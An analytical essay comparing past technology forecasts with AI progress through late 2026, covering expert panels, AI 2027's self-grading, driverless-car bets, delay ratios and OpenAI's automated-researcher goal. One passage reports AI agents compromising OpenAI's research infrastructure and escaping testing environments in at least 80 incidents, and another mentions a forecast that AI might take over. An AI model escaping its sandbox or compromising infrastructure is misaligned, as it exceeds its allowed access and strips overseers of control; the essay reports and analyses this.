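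The largest surprise came in mathematics. In August and September 2025, the panel estimated the probability that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem or substantially help to solve one. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) gives the median expert's estimates as 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. For 2030, a quarter of the experts said 50% or more, and another quarter said 10% or less.

The pessimists noted that mathematicians had solved one of the seven problems in 25 years, and argued that AI recombines known techniques while these problems need new concepts. They thought success at the Olympiad, where teenagers spend a few hours on problems with known solutions, was weak evidence that AI could answer questions that can take a whole career. The optimists answered that mathematics is unusually easy for AI to practise because a computer can check a proof. Many also cited Demis Hassabis, the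 head of Google DeepMind, who had said in January 2025 that his company was close to solving one of the problems, perhaps within a year and a half.

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). Hassabis had predicted the date almost correctly but named the wrong company. AI also helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis in November. Researchers surveyed in 2023 had expected something like this to take 27 years, but it took three, a delay ratio of 0.1.

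Forecasters elsewhere had done little better. The median forecast on Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) was December 2033, though only 14 people contributed and the question had the extra condition that a journal publish the proof. On Metaculus' *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?*, 225 forecasters put the chance at 40%.

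The panel's 10% for 2027 will probably score well because a "yes" is impossible before September 2028. The question counts a problem as solved only when the Clay Institute says so, and the institute waits at least two years after publication. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster on the panel, told Reynolds in *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* that he had spotted this rule and put only 2% on 2027. A good score on this question will therefore reflect knowledge of the rules, not understanding of AI.

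### What about people who expected rapid progress?

Most people in the tournament and the panel were cautious. The best-known forecast from less cautious people is *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. The AI Futures Project, which produced it, graded its own predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). It estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, a delay ratio of about 1.5, and judged most of the descriptive predictions to be on pace.

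The 65% figure depends on how the team averaged its results. Counting each of the 15 numerical predictions equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but seven of the 15 concern computing power, which the team thought was too much weight for one subject. A grade can also change depending on which version of the forecast is used. Progress on METR's measure of task length was at 104% of the pace in a typical run of the team's model, but only 66% of the pace on the graph the team had published, because the graph contained an error.

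The AI 2027 scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test made of 500 real software repairs, would reach 85% by mid-2025, but it was 74.5%. The scenario also overestimated how much AI would speed up AI research, and OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than predicted. But OpenAI's revenue was running at about $20 billion a year, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.

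A survey of 421 people gives a wider sample of this outlook. They were mostly junior AI professionals, and half expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results:

| Question | Starting value | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research tasks (human expert = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
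| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, everyday computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, hacking exercises | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

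These forecasters predicted test scores much better than the cautious groups had. Their written reasons help explain their misses. Some expected companies to avoid publishing high hacking scores because these would attract scrutiny. On revenue, many doubled or tripled a starting value that was months out of date. Even tripling the correct value of $6.4 billion would have given only $19.2 billion, which was too low because revenue grew almost fivefold.

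Two other scorecards each cover more than one category of prediction. The State of AI Report, an annual review, counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among its 69 year-ahead predictions since 2018. *Situational Awareness a two-year scorecard* (2026) grades a 2024 essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, and finds three major predictions on track, one wrong and four unsettled. The wrong one was that freely downloadable models would fade away.

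### Are forecasts of ability too late and forecasts of use too early?

Mostly, yes. This table sorts the forecasts above by their subject:

| | AI did more, or sooner | About right | AI did less, or later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and well-defined tasks | MATH and MMLU (both exercises), QuALITY, Olympiad gold, LiveCodeBench Pro, task length, OSWorld, Cybench, essays, Python, Putnam, theorems, Navier–Stokes | RE-Bench, FrontierMath, video recognition, poker, translation | SWE-bench Verified, resisting attacks on image software, laundry |
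| Jobs, money and public life | Combined revenue of three AI companies | OpenAI's revenue | Radiologists, audits, speed-up of AI research, OpenAI's valuation, public concern |

One likely reason is that passing a test takes only one success by one laboratory, while changing a profession also requires insurers, regulators and employers to act. That can't be the whole explanation, because only five of the 14 first-instance claims about cars, printers and medicine came true. Mathematics and programming also have the advantage that software can attempt a problem thousands of times and easily check its own answers. Such repeated trials are impossible with a printed liver and slow with laundry.

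Revenue forecasts are the main exception, because they have been too low. An AI company can sell another million subscriptions without replacing anything the customer owns, whereas driverless cars had to replace a national fleet of existing cars. Market-size forecasts in the 2010s followed the same pattern, as Wohlers Associates' early forecasts for 3D printing were also too low.

The two rows also reflect different forecasters. Hinton was an enthusiast, while many of those surprised by test scores were professionally cautious. The most useful cases are therefore those where the same people answered both kinds of question. The tournament's participants underestimated AI's test scores and overestimated how fast industry would build carbon-capture machines, which suggests the pattern holds outside AI too. The 421 forecasters overestimated public concern but underestimated revenue, so the evidence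 is mixed.

AI researchers seem to draw the same distinction, even when told not to. In the 2023 survey they gave a 50% chance that machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but a 50% chance that machines could do so for every *occupation* only by 2116. Both questions were about what would be feasible, not what employers would adopt. Grace and colleagues could not explain the gap, but suggested that some respondents may have been thinking of adoption anyway.

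Mayland deliberately forecast AI's abilities and their adoption separately, arguing that abilities build up before society can use them. His forecast for the Millennium problems was 40% for 2030, twice the expert median. But he expected driverless cars to provide only 2.2% of American ride-hailing trips in 2027, against an expert median of 7.3%, because companies must deal with regulators city by city. The share was 0.27% in late 2024, when Waymo gave roughly 150,000 rides a week. In a market that size, half a million rides a week is about 0.9%. From that level, driverless services would need to grow about eightfold to reach the experts' figure and about two and a half times to reach Mayland's.

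## What does the record imply for forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive?

People who doubt that advanced AI is near often point to driverless cars. Their argument against short AI timelines (an AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of ability or effect) has three steps:

1. Companies and experts gave confident, near dates for driverless cars, 3D printing and personalized medicine, and most of those dates slipped.
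2. Today's AI timelines resemble those forecasts.
3. Advanced AI will therefore probably arrive later than forecasters expect.

The first step is nearly right, and most of the disagreement is about the second.

### How confident were people about driverless cars?

Only 4 of the 33 gradable forecasts came true on time. But those forecasts came from people who had chosen to publish a date, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, heard much more caution in private. *Self driving car bets* (Christiano, 2023) describes how he bet at even odds in early 2016, and lost, that the public would be able to hail driverless cars in ten American cities by July 2023. So many people disagreed with him that he made the bet about a dozen times.

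Almost everyone he talked to thought 50% was too high, and the three who worked on driverless cars thought it was crazy. He traces the field's reputation for wild optimism to vague headlines, Elon Musk, and company valuations that could make sense even if success was unlikely. His acquaintances are not a random sample either, but the missed dates don't show that engineers in general were overconfident.

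Christiano put the probability at 60% in April 2016. He now thinks 30–40% would have been right, and that 10% would have been about as unreasonable as 60%. Waymo reached ten cities in early 2026, so his deadline has a delay ratio of about 1.4. When he lost the bets, he gave a new median date for ten of the fifty largest cities. It was two and a half years away, at the start of 2026, and was close to right.

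### How reliable does AI have to be?

Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving software team for about five years, made the best-known comparison between driverless cars and AI. In October 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that this would be the decade of AI agents, not the year of them. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) noted that by "agent" Karpathy meant something like an employee or intern a company would hire. Karpathy dated the start of self-driving to the 1980s and thought it was still unfinished, because he would consider it finished only at a scale where people no longer need a driving licence.

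Andrej Karpathy called the work between a demonstration and a reliable product a "march of nines". A demonstration that succeeds 90% of the time has one nine, and each further nine (99%, then 99.9%) takes about as much work as the one before. He estimated that Tesla gained two or three nines in his five years there.

The nines matter most in long tasks. If an agent gets each step right with probability $p$, it completes $k$ steps without a mistake with probability $p^k$. For a hundred steps,

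$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37, \qquad 0.999^{100} \approx 0.90$$

so a single extra nine turns an agent that usually fails into one that usually succeeds.

Christiano objects that driving depends on constant vigilance and most jobs don't. A software engineer can test code and fix it before anyone uses it, but a car can't undo a collision. If the tests catch nine mistakes in ten, an agent that is right 99% of the time per step does as well as one that is right 99.9% of the time without tests. Driving is also easier to automate where mistakes do little harm. Readers replying to Christiano pointed out that Starship's delivery robots, which move slowly along pavements, had made about 4 million deliveries by April 2023.

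Experience inside OpenAI supports him. In its November report, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), the company estimated that in October its agents completed, without human help, 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. A taxi that finished 46% of its trips would be unusable, but an agent with that success rate is still valuable if someone can discard its failures. The median researcher in OpenAI's survey would have given up 40% of their team's staff to keep the agents, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

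Some mistakes in AI research have serious consequences, though. In July OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it paused one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks, according to its September report, *Research acceleration* (2026). In November California sued the company over at least 80 incidents in which its agents had escaped from testing environments. A rare failure can therefore stop some work at an AI company, much as construction zones took Waymo off the freeways. Christiano also accepts part of Karpathy's point. He thinks that throughout machine learning the gap between "pretty good" and "actually good enough" is much bigger than test scores suggest.

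### Will people adopt it as slowly?

Brooks distinguishes the speeds of new research, hype, large-scale deployment and change in the whole economy, and thinks people go wrong by assuming they are all the same. But he himself underestimated how quickly SpaceX would deploy its Falcon 9 rocket, which had launched 46 times when he wrote his 2018 predictions and 582 times eight years later, growth of 38% a year.

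Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but think people and organisations will determine how fast society changes. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. They treat this as a problem to work on, and ask whether regulators could make testing faster. A year earlier, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that adoption lags decades behind invention where safety is at stake.

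The main argument against applying this record to AI is that software is easy to copy. Waymo has to buy and equip every car, whereas an AI company can run another agent wherever it has spare chips. Before June 2026, OpenAI's agents worked fewer hours in total than its researchers did. By mid-August they were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work, and no carmaker could expand a fleet that fast. Driverless software also has to run on a computer inside the car. One of Christiano's readers estimated that a computer drawing ten times the power would cut a Tesla's range by about 6%. Models in data centres don't have this limit.

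Chips do limit how many copies of an AI can run, and OpenAI expects computing power to matter more as other obstacles shrink. Copying also doesn't remove the liability, licensing and insurance barriers that still keep radiologists employed. Slow adoption is therefore a good reason to doubt that AI will soon transform medicine or the job market. It is only a weak reason to doubt that AI will soon do most of the research inside an AI company, because there the developer is also the customer.

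The speakers' interests are a weak reason to discount their forecasts. AI companies gain when investors believe that powerful AI is close, but some of the shortest timelines come from people who sell no AI. OpenAI's chief scientist has even said that he hopes for a slowdown (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*), though warning people about a product could also advertise how powerful it is. In the 2010s set, the difference between forecasters with and without a stake disappeared when they were compared within each technology.

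### Is AI progress running ahead of its own trend?

Forecasts that extended a measured series did best in the 2010s, and AI has several such series. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one index. It found that the best score rose by 6 points a year among older models and has risen by 14 a year since September 2024, when the first models trained to reason at length appeared. Extending the earlier trend would have underestimated later scores. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* also reports that the length of software tasks AI can complete began growing 40% faster in October 2024.

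The newest evidence concerns AI's contribution to its own development. The evaluation group METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic, and on 5 November 2026 it estimated that the company's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR guessed that about 80% of the recent speed-up came from AI itself, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026). Together the two figures imply that AI multiplies the pace of progress by about

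$$1 + 0.8 \times (1.9 - 1) \approx 1.7$$

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) drew the boldest conclusion from this in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They belong to the team behind the *AI 2027* scenario, and they calculated that AI was speeding up research about five months ahead of that scenario's schedule. Unless the industry deliberately slows down, they now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" some time in 2027. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather keep its AI researchers than the world's best human team working without AI. In August the most bullish of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

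Christiano has also changed his forecast. In 2023, he was slightly more cautious after losing his bets, and gave a 30% chance that by July 2033 AI would have as much economic effect as cheap simulations of any human expert. According to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), in November 2026 he predicted very rapid progress very soon, thought that AI might take over within six to twelve months, and called for a pause. Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030.

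METR's estimate is a weak basis for such large changes. Under other assumptions about how hard the test questions were, the speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and a figure of 1.1 would mean almost no acceleration. METR described the 80% as a guess. It concluded that growth in computing power could not explain the acceleration, but the public version of its report omits the evidence for that conclusion.

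The tests also favour tasks with checkable answers. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* cautions that progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much. Kapoor and colleagues see a widening gap between the two kinds of work. When they had leading AI agents do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the resulting papers.

The 2010s offer no precedent for a technology that speeds up its own research. A driverless car can't design a better one, and the RepRap 3D printer, the closest case, could print many of its own parts but couldn't improve on them. The delays of the 2010s are a poor guide to AI's arrival if AI speeds up its own research as much as Lifland's team believes, but they may be a fairly good one if the unautomated parts of research hold back the rest.

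### Can anyone forecast this?

Dan Luu would put less trust in all these dates. He points out that hardly anyone who makes predictions 10 to 50 years ahead has a record to check, so readers have to judge the method.

Luu thinks some forecasts of advanced AI repeat a habit he blamed for many futurists' misses, applying one big idea to everything. He criticises Bio Anchors, among others, a model that compares the computing power used to train AI with estimates based on the brain. Holden Karnofsky summarised its result as a 50% chance of transformative AI by about 2055 and 80% by 2100. Luu objected that a key variable was made up and that the exact percentages hid this.

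That is a fair criticism of the precision, but it gives no reason to expect AI later, because a made-up variable can err either way. Progress since the forecast suggests that if the 2055 date is wrong, AI will arrive earlier. Luu would presumably trust insiders who knew their subject deeply, and in 2023 they leaned in opposite directions on the two technologies. People working on driverless cars had thought a 30% chance was too high for Christiano's ten cities, whereas the AI researchers Christiano most respected thought 30% was too low for transformative AI by 2033.

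The comparison has a weakness, since Christiano chose whose views to respect. Karpathy is also an insider, and he expected advanced AI to take a decade. Geoffrey Hinton was an insider too when he misjudged the future of radiologists.

### What does a delay ratio do to an AI timeline?

The simplest way to discount a timeline is to multiply the time it allows by a delay ratio from the past:

$$\text{adjusted date} = \text{date of forecast} + \text{ratio} \times \text{time allowed}$$

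The table applies four ratios to three AI timelines. The two high ratios are from driverless cars, with 2.2 for General Motors' taxis and 5 for Musk's promise of complete autonomy. The two low ones are from the 2016 survey of AI researchers, with 0.6 for writing simple Python programs and 0.3 for the Putnam mathematics competition.

| Forecast | Made | Date named | Ratio 0.3 | Ratio 0.6 | Ratio 2.2 | Ratio 5 |
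|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman AI researcher (Lifland and colleagues) | November 2026 | End of 2027 | March 2027 | July 2027 | May 2029 | July 2032 |
| Automated AI researcher (OpenAI) | October 2025 | March 2028 | Already past | April 2027 | February 2031 | December 2037 |
| Machines better than people at every task, 50% chance (2023 survey of AI researchers) | Autumn 2023 | 2047 | About 2031 | About 2038 | About 2077 | About 2145 |

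The choice between 0.3 and 2.2 moves the survey's date by 46 years but the forecast of a superhuman researcher by only 26 months. Someone who believes that forecast and someone who discounts it as heavily as GM's taxi forecast would both want to be ready before the end of the decade.

The small gap also exposes a flaw in the method, because multiplying a short wait always gives a fairly short wait. If a forecaster said "next year" every year, the method would never move the date far. The *AI 2027* team has at least moved its dates both earlier and later. In April 2026 Kokotajlo brought forward his median date for AI that can replace a company's software engineers, from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) attributes the change to faster growth than expected in the length of tasks AI can complete. But Kokotajlo had also cut the task length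 he considered necessary from three years of human work to one, which was a judgement rather than a measurement.

The car and test ratios don't come from AI timelines, but one partial result does. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project raised its estimate of the pace of measurable progress from 65% to about 75% of the pace forecast in *AI 2027*. At that pace, progress takes about 1.3 times as long as forecast, which would move OpenAI's date to January 2029.

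Christiano's correction of his own bet is probably a better model for discounting AI forecasts than any of these ratios. He lowered his probability from 60% to 30–40% and kept the date the same. If "likely in 2027" means about 60%, the same correction gives roughly a one-in-three chance that a superhuman AI researcher will arrive next year. Multiplying by 2.2 gives a single date in 2029 and omits that chance.

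### Will OpenAI have an automated AI researcher by March 2028?

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, set out the company's plan on a livestream in autumn 2025. OpenAI expected AI that could work at the level of a research intern by September 2026 and AI capable of more advanced research by March 2028, according to The Information. It met the first goal on time, whereas none of the eleven company promises about driverless cars was fully met on time.

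The intern goal was modest, since OpenAI defined an intern as a system that does well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A person had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months.

The seven questions drawn from the 2010s forecasts give a mixed picture of the second goal:

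| Question | Answer for March 2028 | Effect on confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Does it extend a series that measures the same thing? | Partly: agents succeed more often, but only at tasks that researchers choose to hand over | Slightly up |
| Could factories and buyers get there in time? | It needs no buyers, only enough chips at one company | Up |
| Would one prototype make it true? | Yes | Up |
| Is the evidence about the thing predicted? | Mostly about easier work | Down |
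| Does the forecaster discuss the slowest step? | Yes, but without estimating how long it will take | Slightly up |
| How far away is the deadline? | 29 months when announced, 16 now | Little |
| Does the forecaster gain if people believe it? | Yes | Little |

In OpenAI's data, agents' unaided success on two-to-four-hour tasks rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, which raised the odds of success from 0.30 to 0.85. If the odds keep multiplying at that rate, agents will succeed on about 92% of these tasks in March 2028. The same calculation also gives about 92% for four-to-eight-hour tasks, where success rose from 13% to 35%. In Karpathy's terms, that is the first nine of reliability. Seven months is a short period to extrapolate from, and EconoTimes reports OpenAI's caution that researchers may have changed what they gave the agents to do.

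The bigger obstacle is that agents do some kinds of work much worse than others. They succeeded at 79% of attempts to monitor training runs for problems but only 25% of attempts to write the code that serves models to users. Very little of what they produced between January and August was high-level planning. People still decide which ideas to pursue and which results to believe, and OpenAI calls humans "central to AI development" (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*). OpenAI expects the work agents can't do to become the main limit on progress as they take over everything else.

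OpenAI will probably have something in March 2028 that it can reasonably call an automated AI researcher, because it describes the goal as a system working "under human supervision". People could then argue about how much supervision is too much, as they did about Waymo's remote staff. It would be much easier to judge whether OpenAI had met its goal if there were published results on how often agents finish week-long projects without human help, and on whether expert reviewers accept the agents' papers without knowing who wrote them.
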